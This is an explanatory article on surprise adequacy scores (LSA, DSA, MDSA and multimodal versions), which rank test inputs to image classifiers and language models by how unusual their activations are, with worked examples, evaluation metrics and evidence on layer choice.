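# Surprise adequacy: ranking test inputs for neural networks and language models by how unusual their activations are

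## Why testers rank inputs before labelling them

Surprise adequacy (SA) is a family of scores for test inputs to neural networks. Each score measures how far the network's activations on one input are from its activations on a reference set of inputs. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced SA for image classifiers and self-driving models. Testers use SA mainly to decide which inputs a person should check first.

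Testers have to choose which inputs to label because labelling is expensive. A team may have ten thousand photographs but only enough money to label three hundred. Until someone supplies a photograph's label (the correct answer), nobody knows whether the network got it right. Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* that labels usually cost far more than inputs. They add that this is almost unavoidable, because if a program could produce the right answers automatically, the team would not need the network. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) note in *DeepGini* that ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled pictures, took more than 49,000 workers about nine years.

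Deployed systems collect inputs faster than anyone can label them. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, describe products that record a constant stream of unlabelled inputs. Complaints and crashes are a poor guide to which inputs are worth labelling, because the surrounding software sometimes compensates for a wrong prediction and hides the error.

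The usual response is test prioritisation, which means ordering the inputs so that those likely to fail come first, then labelling from the top until the budget runs out. If a classifier errs on 2% of ten thousand photographs, a random three hundred will contain about six of its two hundred failures. A good ranking could put dozens in the first three hundred. However, the labelled inputs would no longer represent the pool, so a tester who finds 90 failures in those three hundred cannot conclude that the network errs 30% of the time.

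### Networks, classifiers and language models

A neuron in an artificial network takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, the last gives the result, and the hidden layers between them do the intermediate computation. Training sets the weights by adjusting them over a large set of labelled examples.

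A neural network classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces one number per class, and a function called softmax turns these into positive values that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by their sum. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts the first class. Byun and colleagues warn against reading 0.67 as the chance that the prediction is right, because an attacker can alter a picture of an ostrich so slightly that people see no change, and the classifier may then label it a panda with a softmax value of 99%. This is one reason to examine activations in earlier layers.

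A large language model is also a neural network, but it works on text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its output one token at a time. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, a list of numbers called the hidden state. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so a text of 50 tokens gives 1,600 hidden states.

Developers who build software on a language model usually write a prompt template, which is a fixed instruction with a gap for text that changes. The template might ask the model to correct the spelling of a sentence, and the program inserts a different sentence each time. A tester treats the inserted sentence as the input, while the model and the template stay the same. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) note in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* that existing tools mostly treat the template as the unit of testing and offer little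 help in choosing inputs economically, although running the inputs and judging the outputs are both costly.

Judging a language model's answers is harder than labelling photographs, because many prompts have no agreed right answer and a person has to assess what the model wrote. Running the tests also takes more effort. Feng and colleagues considered the effort of running a classifier negligible compared with labelling, but a language model is slower and can answer the same input correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) therefore ran each input ten times and counted it as passing only if more than five answers were correct. A score that a tester can compute before the model writes anything would save most of that effort.

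### How to tell a good ranking from a bad one

Researchers judge rankings on inputs whose labels they already have. For example, a ranking might order ten inputs from highest score to lowest, with the two that fail at ranks 1 and 4.

The simplest measure is failure@N, the number of failing inputs among the first N. Here failure@3 is 1. Failure@N suits a tester who can label only a fixed number of inputs, but it depends heavily on how common failures are. If nine inputs in ten fail, a random hundred contains about ninety failures, so no ranking can add many more.

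ROC-AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failing input scores higher than a randomly chosen passing one. Two failing and eight passing inputs make 16 pairs. The failure at rank 1 scores higher than all eight passing inputs, and the failure at rank 4 scores higher than six of them, so ROC-AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. A score unrelated to failure gives 0.5 on average.

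The average percentage of faults detected (APFD) comes from the testing of ordinary software and rewards failures that appear early. For n inputs with k failures at ranks o₁ to oₖ, treating each failing input as a fault of its own:

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + oₖ)/(kn) + 1/(2n)

In the example, the ranks add up to 5 and kn is 20, so APFD = 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. If the failures had been at ranks 7 and 10, APFD would have been 0.20.

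| Ranks of the two failures | failure@3 | ROC-AUC | APFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (best possible) | 2 | 1.000 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| 7 and 10 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Random order, on average | 0.6 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

A perfect ranking does not reach an APFD of 1, because two failures cannot both come first. The maximum falls as failures become more common, and is only 0.75 when half the inputs fail. Researchers have adjusted for this in different ways while still calling the result APFD, which makes their figures hard to compare. Feng and colleagues rescale it so that the worst order gets 0 and the best gets 1. This turns the 0.80 above into 0.875, which equals the ROC-AUC, as it always does when there are no ties. Byun and colleagues count the failures found after each input, add up those counts, and divide by the total that an ideal order would give. This gives the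 same ranking 17/19, or about 0.89.

Spearman rank correlation requires finer data than pass or fail. It measures how closely two orderings of the same inputs agree, such as an ordering by score and an ordering by the share of wrong answers over repeated runs. It is 1 when the orderings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of inputs and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank.

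Suppose the two orderings in the example agree except that the input at rank 4 belongs at rank 2, which moves the inputs at ranks 2 and 3 down one place each. The rank differences are 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 36/990, or about 0.96. Now suppose the two failing inputs are still the most failure-prone, but the true order of the eight passing inputs is the reverse of their order by score. The correlation falls to −0.20, while failure@3, ROC-AUC and APFD stay the same. A tester looking for failures cares little about the order of the passing inputs, so a weak Spearman correlation is less serious than it looks.

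### Why counting neurons is not enough

The first attempts to find good test inputs for networks borrowed from ordinary software testing, where a test adequacy criterion is a rule for judging whether a set of tests exercises a program thoroughly enough. The best-known criterion is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that at least one test runs. It is useful because a bug in a line that no test runs will go unnoticed. It works badly for networks because, as Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) explain in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing*, a network's behaviour does not lie in branches of code. A typical image classifier performs the same arithmetic steps on every picture, so a single picture runs all the code.

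Neuron coverage, which counts neurons instead of statements, is the share of neurons whose activation rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. *Testing Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that the original study found test sets with higher coverage more likely to expose wrong classifications, and that later studies confirmed this. Other evidence is less favourable, such as *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). But these results are about whole test sets, and a tester who can label only three hundred inputs has to compare individual inputs.

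Some pictures push more neurons over the threshold than others, but it is unclear why that should make them better tests. Later versions of the measure distinguish more finely between sets of inputs but are useless for ranking single inputs. For example, k-multisection coverage divides the range of activations that each neuron showed during training into k sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. A single input gives each neuron one activation, which normally falls in one section, so almost every input covers exactly 1/k of the total. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that were ever among the k most active in their layer, so a single input always covers k neurons per layer.

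A tester can instead pick, at each step, the input that adds the most new coverage. Once no input adds any, the criterion cannot rank those that remain. When Feng and colleagues tried this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a small network, 22 images were enough to reach maximum coverage at a threshold of 0.75, and one image was enough at a threshold of zero.

Measured results are about as poor as this suggests. Weiss and Tonella trained networks for four datasets, repeating each experiment 100 times, and compared many ways of ranking the test inputs. On ordinary digit images, the coverage methods they tabulate reached an APFD between 39% and 57%, where random order gives 50%. On film reviews, putting the inputs with the most neurons above 0.75 first gave 27%, well below random order. The best coverage result, 70% on a test set that included artificially corrupted digits, came from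 a version that counts only neurons activated above their highest value on the training data. That version already compares the new input with the training data, but this can't fully explain its result, because a similar version that also counts activations below the training range scored only 45% on the same images.

### The idea of surprise

In 2018, Kim and colleagues started from the premise that a network is more likely to err on inputs unlike those it was trained on. To measure this difference, they run the training inputs through the network and record the activations of chosen neurons as a list of numbers for each input, called its activation trace. They then record the trace of a new input and calculate how far it lies from the training traces, either by estimating how densely those traces fill the space around it or by measuring distances to particular neighbours. Each input gets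 its own score. Because the activations stay as continuous quantities, the score reflects how far the input departs from the familiar range, information that is lost in a count of neurons.

Ranking inputs by surprise assumes that a network is more likely to fail when its activations are unusual, and this has to be tested. A network may classify an odd photograph correctly, and it may misclassify a digit that is half a 4 and half a 9 even though the digit's activation trace is close to the training traces. The first evidence was encouraging. Kim and colleagues sorted test images by surprise for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They then measured accuracy on larger and larger groups of the images, and it fell as they added the more surprising ones.

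*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* originally proposed surprise as a criterion for judging test sets, not as an order for labelling inputs. A good test set should range from familiar inputs to strange ones, and a good single input should be "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". In 2019, Byun and colleagues used surprise to rank inputs, with the highest scores first. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) then used the scores to choose which images to label in an industrial driving project. For language models, *Clotho* also ranks the highest scores first, but it measures surprise against a small labelled set of inputs that the model handles correctly on one task, instead of against the training data.

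The inputs at the top of the ranking may be too surprising to be useful, which is the concern behind "not overtly". A traffic sign is very surprising to a classifier of animal photographs, but testing it shows nothing about how well the classifier recognises animals. How much this matters probably depends on the source of the inputs. Those recorded from real use are mostly ones the system has to handle, even if they look strange, but a program that generates test inputs can fill the top of the ranking with ones no user would ever send.

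## Which activations are recorded

A surprise score depends on which neurons the tester records. In 2018, Kim and colleagues defined the activation trace for any chosen group of neurons. The tester picks n neurons and puts them in a fixed order. If aᵢ(x) is the activation of the i-th neuron when the network processes input x, the activation trace of x is

AT(x) = (a₁(x), a₂(x), …, aₙ(x))

With three neurons, the trace of one photograph might be (0.0, 1.3, 0.4). The neurons must be in the same order for every input, so that the first number always belongs to the same neuron and the traces are points in one n-dimensional space. Recording a trace adds almost no computation, because the network computes these numbers anyway.

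The trace could include every neuron, but testers usually record a single layer. One reason is that likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA), which scores an input by how sparse the reference traces are around it, needs a covariance matrix that grows quickly with the number of neurons. The matrix has one row and one column per neuron, and holds each neuron's variance and a measure of how each pair of neurons varies together. The network that Kim and colleagues later used for ImageNet has 76,267 neurons, so its full covariance matrix would have about 5.8 billion entries and fill roughly 47 gigabytes. Even for their much smaller CIFAR-10 network, with 2,208 neurons, they found LSA over all neurons infeasible because of "precision loss". The other reason is that later layers, as Weiss and Tonella note, work on higher-level features of the input, which should make them better suited to measuring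 surprise than layers close to the pixels.

### Neurons that barely change

Some neurons in the chosen layer have almost the same activation for every training input. Kim and colleagues drop a neuron from LSA if the variance of its activation over the training set is below a threshold, by default 10⁻⁵ (a standard deviation of about 0.003). A neuron with activations of 0.500, 0.501, 0.499 and 0.500 on four inputs has a variance of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the filter removes it.

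Kim and colleagues gave two reasons for the filter: neurons that barely vary add little information, and dropping them saves computation. The filter also helps avoid a numerical problem. LSA measures deviations relative to how much the training traces vary, which requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. For neurons that vary independently, this means dividing each squared deviation by the neuron's variance, so a tiny change in an almost constant neuron can outweigh much larger changes in others. For example, a deviation of 0.2 in a neuron with variance 0.04 contributes 0.04/0.04 = 1, while a deviation of only 0.01 in a neuron with variance 0.000001 contributes 0.0001/0.000001 = 100. If a neuron's variance is exactly zero, the matrix has no inverse and the calculation fails. The instructions for Kim, Feldt and Yoo's code tell users to raise the threshold if the program stops with an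 error about infinite or undefined values.

The filter can discard useful information, because a neuron that was silent on every training image and fires on a new one may be a real sign of novelty. It also addresses only one cause of the failure. SciPy's *gaussian_kde*, the Python function usually used to estimate the density, does not support data that lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. This can happen when two neurons always rise and fall together, even if both vary widely, or when there are too few reference inputs. In 2023, Kim and colleagues got no valid LSA result for CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, when they used a tenth of the training data. They estimated a separate density for each class, which left about 50 traces per class in a layer of 64 neurons. Fifty points span at most 49 dimensions, so the shortage of traces is the likely cause.

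SciPy recommends principal component analysis (PCA) for such data, which replaces the original coordinates with a smaller number of combinations that capture most of the variation. Weiss and Tonella instead let the user keep only a set number of neurons, those with the highest variance, and add a small value to the diagonal of the covariance matrix to help prevent the calculation from failing. If it still fails, their program returns a surprise of 0, so a tester who sees many zeros should check whether the calculation failed before drawing conclusions about the inputs.

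### How much the layer matters in image classifiers

Most of the evidence on layers comes from adversarial images, which are pictures altered to fool the network. Kim and colleagues applied five attacks to the test images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, making 10,000 adversarial images per attack for each dataset. They fitted a simple classifier to the surprise scores of 1,000 original and 1,000 adversarial images and tested it on the rest. ROC-AUC here compares adversarial images with originals instead of failing inputs with passing ones.

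The table gives their MNIST results for two attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels in one step, while the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) scores an input by its distance to particular reference traces instead of by density.

| Layer, from first to last | LSA, FGSM | LSA, Carlini–Wagner | DSA, Carlini–Wagner |
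|---|---|---|---|
| First activation layer | 100.00% | 99.48% | 99.39% |
| Second activation layer | 100.00% | 99.23% | 99.69% |
| Pooling layer | 100.00% | 99.61% | 99.69% |
| Last hidden layer | 93.29% | 37.96% | 99.10% |

LSA detects Carlini–Wagner images almost perfectly at the pooling layer but does worse than guessing at the last hidden layer, where it scores 37.96%. This score means that the original image ranks above the adversarial one in about 62 of 100 random pairs. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the adversarial images being less surprising than the originals at that layer. Reversing the order would raise the score to about 62%, but a tester who doesn't know that it is reversed will label the wrong images first. DSA reaches 99.10% at the same layer, so the layer does contain useful information, and the failure comes from combining it with LSA.

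On CIFAR-10, the best layer depends on the attack, and no single layer was close to best for both FGSM and one version of the basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps. At the third pooling layer, close to the end of the network, LSA detected the iterative attack with a ROC-AUC of 99.77% but FGSM with only 63.46%. LSA detected FGSM best at the first pooling layer, with a ROC-AUC of 93.31%, compared with 78.89% for the iterative attack.

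Recording all the neurons does not always work better than recording a single layer. For DSA on CIFAR-10, where it was possible to use all the neurons, the last hidden layer alone did better on three attacks and worse on two. Its largest gain was from 71.66% to 90.47%. The best single layer did better than all the neurons on four of the five attacks, but finding that layer required knowing which images were adversarial.

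In 2018, Kim and colleagues concluded that DSA benefits from deeper layers and that LSA shows no clear pattern. Their 2023 study added more datasets and a third score, Mahalanobis-distance surprise adequacy, and the advantage of depth largely disappeared. The deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 combinations of dataset, score and attack. Reversals were rare, with 15 of 736 individual results below 50%. The study's default layer is the last hidden one for MNIST, an intermediate one for CIFAR-10 and an early one for Dave-2, a network that steers a car.

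Even when the layer is fixed, the variance filter can change the result. The 2023 study varied the threshold at the last hidden layer of its MNIST network, with these results for LSA:

| Variance threshold | Neurons kept, of 128 | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4 | 83.78% | 61.47% |
| 10⁻³ | 70 | 91.57% | 61.64% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 111 | 90.13% | 64.45% |
| 10⁻⁵ (default) | 120 | 90.15% | 33.64% |
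| No filter | 128 | 89.86% | 68.88% |

Dropping eight neurons halved the Carlini–Wagner result, and dropping nine more restored most of it, while the FGSM result hardly changed. These changes follow no obvious pattern. The poor result at the last hidden layer may be due as much to a few problematic neurons as to the layer's depth. A threshold also does not carry over from one network to another, because it depends on the scale of the activations. A threshold of 10⁻² kept 4 of 128 neurons for MNIST, none for CIFAR-10 and 127 for a network that reads house numbers.

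Results also vary because of randomness in training. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, trained the same MNIST architecture 100 times and measured how well surprise detected adversarial images each time. The ROC-AUC of LSA ranged from 0.882 to 0.963, although only the random elements of training differed. A difference of a few points between two layers of one trained network may therefore mean little. The fall from 99.61% to 37.96% is far too large for training randomness to explain.

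All these figures concern deliberately altered images. Weiss and colleagues point out that this kind of test measures only how well original images can be told apart from modified ones, regardless of whether the network classified them correctly. A layer that reveals adversarial changes may not be the best one for ranking ordinary mistakes.

### Token and layer in a language model

In a language model, the tester has to choose a token as well as a layer. Recording every activation is even less practical than in a classifier. In Llama 3.1 8B, a 50-token prompt produces 1,600 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, or about 6.5 million numbers. Prompts also differ in length, so their full traces would have different numbers of entries and could not be points in the same space. A single hidden state avoids both problems because it has only 4,096 numbers, however long the prompt is.

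The last token's hidden state is recorded because it is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt. Most current language models are decoder-only, which means that they process text from left to right. At each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's hidden state, but never from later ones. In the prompt "Correct the spelling: I recieve mail", the hidden state for "Correct" is the same whatever follows, and the hidden state for "I" can reflect the instruction but not the misspelt word. The hidden state for the last token can reflect both the instruction and the complete input. The model also computes the first token of its answer from this position, so the information it needs to begin answering has to be available there.

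This hidden state is a summary of 4,096 numbers, so it may lose some details of a long prompt. When the template ends with fixed words, the last token is identical in every prompt, so any difference between two traces must come from the text before it.

*Clotho*, by Yoon and colleagues, uses the last prompt token for these reasons. They also considered the last output token, but its hidden state exists only after the model has written an answer.

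The layer was harder to choose. Yoon and colleagues took the last-token hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B for two tasks, correcting misspelt words and finding syntax errors in Python code. They plotted the states from different layers in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbouring points close together, and coloured each input by how well the model had done on it. Passing and failing inputs were mixed in early layers and began to separate in the middle layers, most clearly in the second half of the network. This agreed with earlier work, including studies that train small classifiers on hidden states to recognise false statements. Yoon and colleagues settled on two-thirds of the model's depth, roughly layer 21 of 32 in Llama. *Clotho* reduces the vector from this layer with PCA before estimating a density.

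A t-SNE map is weak evidence for a precise depth, because t-SNE distorts distances and a person has to judge the separation by eye. Yoon and colleagues later tested the choice of depth on Llama, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B by running *Clotho* at other depths with the same number of labelled inputs. They measured the Spearman correlation between *Clotho*'s scores and the share of correct answers over repeated runs. On average, the correlation was 12.5% lower at half depth and 38.8% lower at one-third depth. For example, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to 0.35 at half depth and to about 0.24 at one-third depth.

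The models behind these averages differed. Llama and Mistral did about as well at half depth as at two-thirds, so most of the average drop at half depth must come from Gemma, which did better at deeper layers. The comparison gives good reason to avoid the first third of the network, but it doesn't show that two-thirds is the best depth. Yoon and colleagues report no results for layers beyond it, and a later layer might work better still, especially for Gemma.

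### Choosing a layer without labels

Testers need labels to find out which layer works, but they use surprise because they don't have labels. They can't detect a bad choice of layer from the scores alone. For example, LSA at the last hidden layer of the MNIST network still scores and ranks every image, even when it puts the altered images in the wrong half of the ranking.

To choose a layer, testers can create test cases with known answers, for example by attacking images that already have labels. However, the CIFAR-10 results show that a layer chosen for its success against one attack can be a poor choice against another. Using labelled examples from the data the system will process is safer, but takes part of the labelling budget.

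A small random sample helps to rule out the worst layers. With 100 labelled inputs, of which 20 fail, an estimated ROC-AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07. That is precise enough to identify a layer whose true value is 0.38, but not to distinguish 0.70 from 0.73. Choosing the best of a language model's 32 layers on such a sample would be mostly luck, so it makes more sense to compare three or four depths chosen in advance. *Clotho* already collects up to 500 labelled inputs for each task and uses them to choose the number of PCA dimensions. It could also use them to compare a few layers, but Yoon and colleagues kept the depth fixed and suggest that other models and tasks may need their own choice.

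## How distance from the reference set becomes a score

LSA, DSA and MDSA are formulas that each turn a new trace into a single number. LSA estimates how densely reference traces surround the new one, DSA compares distances to the nearest reference traces, and MDSA measures the distance from the centre of the reference traces.

A small example shows how the three scores differ. Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons, so every trace is a point on a plane. The reference set has four traces of class A, at (−4, 0), (4, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), and one trace of class B, at (0, 6). The network assigns two new inputs to class A: p, with trace (3, 0), and q, with trace (0, 3). The mean of the A traces is (0, 0), so p and q are both 3 units from it. But the A traces extend 4 units from the mean horizontally and only 1 unit vertically, so p is within the usual range of the class and q is well outside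 it. A useful score should therefore be higher for q.

In the formulas below, AT(x) is the activation trace of input x, N is the number of reference traces and d is the number of neurons in each trace.

### LSA: how crowded the surroundings are

LSA uses kernel density estimation (KDE), which works like a smoothed histogram. KDE places a bell-shaped bump, called a kernel, on every reference trace and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new trace. LSA is the negative logarithm of that average:

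f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ K_H(AT(x) − AT(xᵢ))

LSA(x) = −log f(x)

Here xᵢ is the i-th reference input, Σᵢ means adding up over all N of them, and f(x) is the estimated density. K_H(u) is the height of a bump at displacement u from its centre. Kim and colleagues chose a Gaussian kernel in 2018, for which

K_H(u) = exp(−½ uᵀH⁻¹u) / √((2π)ᵈ |H|)

The bandwidth matrix H, with inverse H⁻¹ and determinant |H|, sets how wide the bumps are in each direction. The product uᵀH⁻¹u is a squared distance measured relative to the bump's width.

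A kernel of width 1 in every direction has height exp(−r²/2)/(2π) at distance r. Since the network assigned p to class A, only the four A traces count. The one at (4, 0) is 1 unit from p and contributes exp(−0.5), or 0.607, before the division by 2π. The two at (0, −1) and (0, 1) contribute 0.007 each, and the fourth contributes almost nothing. These add up to 0.620, so the density is 0.620/(4 × 2π) = 0.0247 and LSA is 3.70. The same calculation for q gives a density of 0.0054 and an LSA of 5.22.

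The logarithm doesn't change the ranking, but it makes very small densities easier to compare. A density, unlike a probability, can be greater than 1, which makes LSA negative. In 2023, Kim and colleagues set a range of LSA values for MNIST from −180 to 2,000. These values mean little outside one network and layer, so a threshold that works for one network can't be assumed to work for another.

The bandwidth strongly affects the result. Halving the kernel width in the example gives scores of 3.84 and 9.84, so q stands out much more. Tripling the original width gives 4.65 and 4.88, which hardly separates the two inputs. According to the SciPy documentation, the bandwidth matters much more than the shape of the kernel. Weiss and colleagues tried several bandwidths on MNIST networks and found that the choice affected both how well LSA detected altered images and how much the result varied between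 trained networks.

Most LSA code uses a default called Scott's rule. It takes the covariance matrix of the reference traces and multiplies it by the square of this factor:

factor = N^(−1/(d + 4))

For the four A traces, Scott's rule gives a factor of 0.79. The kernel then has the same shape as the class, wide horizontally and narrow vertically, and the scores become 3.51 for p and 8.50 for q. The rule also gave good and fairly stable results in the bandwidth test by Weiss and colleagues.

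When traces are long, the rule can make the bumps so wide that they blur together separate groups within a class. For 6,000 references and 128 neurons the factor is 0.94, so each bump is almost as wide as the whole class in every direction. More data barely helps, because halving the width would take 2¹³² times as many references, or about 3 × 10⁴³ in total.

KDE can also fail outright when there are too few references for the covariance matrix to have an inverse. This is probably what happened with the CIFAR-100 sample. Kim and colleagues also could not compute LSA for ImageNet from a tenth of its training data, about 128 images for each of the 1,000 classes.

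Inputs very far from the references cause a different problem, because their density can be too small for a computer to store. An LSA of 2,000 corresponds to a density of e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, but the smallest positive number in the usual 64-bit format is about e⁻⁷⁴⁴. If a program computes the density before taking its logarithm, it gets zero, and the score becomes infinite. Several very surprising inputs may then tie at the top of the ranking. SciPy has a separate function that avoids this by computing the logarithm directly. Even so, dnn-tip's *Surprise Adequacy*, the documentation of a Python library for ranking test inputs, warns that KDE is numerically unstable and suggests that MDSA may work better in practice.

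### DSA: the nearest references

DSA needs no density. It starts from the nearest reference trace that the network assigns to the same class as the new input, then finds the nearest trace of any other class to that reference:

DSA(x) = ‖AT(x) − AT(x_a)‖ / ‖AT(x_a) − AT(x_b)‖

The double bars mean straight-line distance. The input x_a is the reference nearest to x among those with the same predicted class, and x_b is the reference nearest to x_a among those with a different predicted class.

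For p, the nearest A trace is (4, 0), at distance 1. That trace is √52, or 7.21, from the B trace at (0, 6), so DSA is 1/7.21 = 0.14. For q, the nearest A trace is (0, 1), at distance 2. That trace is 5 from the B trace, so DSA is 2/5 = 0.40. A DSA above 1 means that the new trace is farther from the nearest reference trace in its own class than that reference trace is from another class.

The second distance starts from x_a, whereas Kim and Yoo, in *Multimodal Surprise Adequacy Analysis of Inputs for Natural Language Processing DNN Models*, describe both distances as starting from the new input. Their version would give 0.15 for p and 0.67 for q. It ranks p and q in the same order but gives much higher scores to inputs close to another class, so published DSA values are comparable only if they come from the same formula.

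DSA assumes that inputs near the boundary between classes are surprising. That makes sense for a classifier, but a network that predicts a steering angle has no classes and therefore no boundary. Kim and colleagues considered using distance alone for such networks but rejected this because a trace can be far from one reference and still lie in a crowded region.

DSA also depends on just two reference traces, so a single odd one can change the score. Weiss and colleagues point out that a new input close to a noisy training example wrongly appears unsurprising. Suppose the reference set also contained a stray A trace at (0, 3.2), perhaps from a mislabelled or badly scanned image. It would be the nearest reference to q, 0.2 away, and would be 2.8 from the B trace. DSA for q would fall from 0.40 to 0.07, below the 0.14 for p, which would reverse the ranking. A stray trace affects LSA less when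 the reference set is large, because it adds only one bump to an average over thousands.

Straight-line distance also gives a difference of 1 the same weight in every neuron. If one neuron ranges from 0 to 100 and the others from 0 to 1, that neuron largely determines which references are nearest. MDSA corrects for these differences in range.

### MDSA: distance from the centre

*Surprise Adequacy* scores based on KDE become slow for large training sets, because KDE compares each new trace with every reference. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* introduced MDSA to avoid those comparisons in the driving project, where every pixel of every training image supplied a trace. MDSA summarises the references by their mean and covariance matrix:

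MDSA(x) = √((AT(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (AT(x) − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the reference traces and C⁻¹ is the inverse of their covariance matrix C. When the neurons vary independently, the distance is found by dividing each squared deviation by that neuron's variance, adding the results and taking the square root. When neurons tend to rise and fall together, C⁻¹ also accounts for this, so a trace that breaks the usual pattern scores higher.

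For the A traces, the variance is (16 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4 = 8 from side to side and (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 from top to bottom, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. MDSA is therefore √(9/8) = 1.06 for p and √(9/0.5) = 4.24 for q. Some programs divide by N − 1 instead of N when they compute the covariance, which lowers both scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged.

The 2023 article by Kim and colleagues prints the formula with C where C⁻¹ should be. This must be a misprint, because the same article includes matrix inversion in the computation MDSA requires, and both the 2020 paper and Kim and Yoo print the inverse. Anyone who used the misprinted formula would get √(9 × 8) = 8.49 for p and √(9 × 0.5) = 2.12 for q, and would rank the ordinary input above the strange one.

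Although its name refers to distance, MDSA is closely related to LSA. If the reference density is a single Gaussian bell with mean μ and covariance C, then

LSA(x) = ½ MDSA(x)² + ½ log |C| + (d/2) log 2π

The last two terms are the same for every input, so both scores rank the inputs in the same order. MDSA therefore assumes that the references form a single cloud that is densest in the middle and thins out in each direction at a rate set by its spread in that direction.

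MDSA also needs enough references to estimate C. With too few, it may still produce scores but rank the inputs poorly. Kim and colleagues obtained MDSA scores from a tenth of the CIFAR-100 training data, where LSA failed, but the ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.64 with the ranking from the full training data.

### Where the three scores disagree

All three scores rank q above p, but a third input, s, shows that they can disagree. Its trace is (−8, 0), twice as far out as the leftmost A trace but along the direction where the class is widest.

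| Input | LSA, width 1 | LSA, Scott's rule | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (3, 0) | 3.70 | 3.51 | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| q (0, 3) | 5.22 | 8.50 | 0.40 | 4.24 |
| s (−8, 0) | 11.22 | 4.92 | 0.55 | 2.83 |

DSA and LSA with the round kernel give s the highest score, because its nearest reference is 4 units away. MDSA gives q the highest score, because 3 units in the narrow direction is more unusual for this class than 8 units in the wide one. With Scott's rule, LSA also gives q the highest score, because its kernel uses the same covariance matrix as MDSA.

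Real networks show a similar pattern. In 2023, Kim and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.67 to 0.94 between LSA and MDSA rankings across six networks. DSA agreed fairly well with both on three of the four classifiers, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.86. But on CIFAR-10, its correlation was only 0.10 with LSA and 0.23 with MDSA. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it requires the least computation. MDSA is a reasonable substitute for LSA, but on a network like the CIFAR-10 one, replacing DSA with MDSA would give testers largely different inputs.

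### When the references have more than one centre

Measuring distance from a single centre can give very misleading scores when the references form separate groups. For example, a layer with one neuron might have references at −6, −4, 4 and 6, which have a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. MDSA gives an input at 0 the lowest possible score, 0, although the nearest references are 4 units away. An input at 5 gets a higher score, 5/√26 = 0.98, although it is only 1 unit from the references at 4 and 6.

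LSA keeps every reference, so in principle it should handle this better. With a kernel of width 1 it does, giving 9.6 at 0 and 2.1 at 5. With Scott's rule it gives 3.04 at 0 and 3.05 at 5, so the input in the gap is again slightly less surprising. The gap between the groups increases the overall variance, so the rule widens the kernel, which spreads density into the gap. According to SciPy's documentation, its default kernel width tends to oversmooth data with several peaks. In this one-neuron example, thousands of references would narrow the kernel enough to solve the problem, but with 128 neurons, adding references hardly narrows it.

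Kim and Yoo found such groups in networks that process text. They plotted traces from an image classifier for CIFAR-10 and from a network that labels words as names of people, places or organisations. The image traces formed one cluster per class, while the traces of words with the same label formed several subgroups. Kim and Yoo tentatively suggest that this is because words are discrete and their meaning depends on context. They adapted LSA and MDSA to reference sets with several groups and called the new versions multimodal, the statistical term for a distribution with more than one peak.

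Multimodal LSA (MLSA) replaces KDE with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which describes the references with a small number of bells, each with its own position, size and shape:

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(AT(x) | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

MLSA(x) = −log f(x)

The sum runs over K components. N(AT(x) | μⱼ, Cⱼ) is the value at AT(x) of a Gaussian density with mean μⱼ and covariance Cⱼ. The weight wⱼ is component j's share of the total density, and the weights add up to 1. KDE is the special case with one component for each reference, equal weights and the same covariance for every component.

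Two components suit the one-neuron example, with means of −5 and 5, variances of 1 and weights of one half. At 5, the density is about 0.20, half the peak height of a standard normal curve, and the score is 1.6. An input at 0 is 5 standard deviations from both means and scores 13.4, so the input in the gap is now clearly the more surprising one.

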